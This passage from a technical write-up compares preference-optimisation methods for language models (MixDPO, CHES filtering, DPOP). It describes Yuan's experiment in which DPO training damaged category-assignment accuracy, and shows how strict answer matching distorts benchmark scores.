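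MixDPO, the paper's own method, limits imitation to a small part of the data. It sorts the pairs by the difference between their quality ratings and applies DPO to those with larger differences. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. Raising this threshold to 1.5 moved about 23,000 more pairs from DPO to supervised fine-tuning, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 3.8%. The change also left fewer pairs for DPO, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the fall came from the extra imitation.

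MixDPO's advantage also depended on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, MixDPO scored 16.6% on the first of two reported win rates, while DPO scored 20.4%.

Filtering by CHES score helped with refusals but lowered task scores here, and removing more data lowered them further. This fits Razin and colleagues' view that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where removing the pairs that cause it may also remove useful comparisons. Computing CHES scores for 60,000 pairs took 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, longer than the 40 minutes needed for training.

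DPOP scored higher than DPO in Cho and colleagues' small model but far lower in this comparison, although both comparisons used UltraFeedback. One benchmark, IFEval, measures whether an answer follows explicit rules, while the other, AlpacaEval 2, uses a judge to decide which answer is better overall. The models also differed in size and starting point, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

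### Abilities outside the preference data

In Yuan's experiment, the model became much worse at one task even though the chosen responses stayed near their probability under the reference model. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and specified the main analysis before running six of them.

The training data consisted of 549 preference pairs about companies' financial filings. In about two-thirds of them, the chosen response was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without figures or dates. The other pairs trained the model to call the right software tool.

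Yuan then ran tests on three tasks, with 160 questions each: extracting three fields from a passage, writing a tool call in JSON, and assigning a request to one of five categories. Only the tool calls resembled anything in the preference data.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in the correct answer's log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
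| Writing tool calls | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Choosing a category | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

Accuracy at choosing a category fell in every run, by 17 to 45 percentage points. Early in training, most errors were valid but incorrect categories. When the margin reached about 3, nearly 20% of answers were invalid, often because the model had invented a label such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Invalid answers later became less common, while the share of valid but incorrect categories kept rising and ended at 26%.

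Yuan suggests that training on long analytical answers interfered with a task that requires a very short one. Three tasks are too few to test this idea. A lack of relevant training pairs can't explain the damage alone, because extraction had none either and barely changed. Lower log-probabilities don't fully explain it, since a correct answer can become much less likely and still remain the model's first choice. Correct tool calls lost over two-thirds as much log-probability per token as correct categories did, but tool-calling accuracy fell by only 3.5 points.

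The chosen responses may also have temporarily become less likely during training. Yuan trained and tested the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits. When Yuan measured the same training runs on the uncompressed base model, the chosen responses had lost 0.17 in log-probability per token at a margin of about 3, then recovered most of that loss. The drop coincided with the lowest average accuracy at choosing categories, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

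DPOP's penalty probably wouldn't have prevented this damage. It depends only on the chosen responses in the training pairs, and their likelihood ended close to its reference level. The correct categories never appeared in those responses, so the penalty would not have increased as the categories became less likely. Developers would need to test such tasks separately or include examples of them in the training data.

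Scores on such tests can depend heavily on how strictly answers are matched. Midway through Yuan's training, extraction accuracy was 62% under exact text matching, because the model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". It was 99% when equivalent answers were accepted. Before preference training, Li's 3-billion-parameter model scored 11% on GSM8K under strict answer matching and 63% under a more flexible rule. Differences of one or two points between preference losses on such a benchmark may therefore reflect answer formatting as well as reasoning ability.
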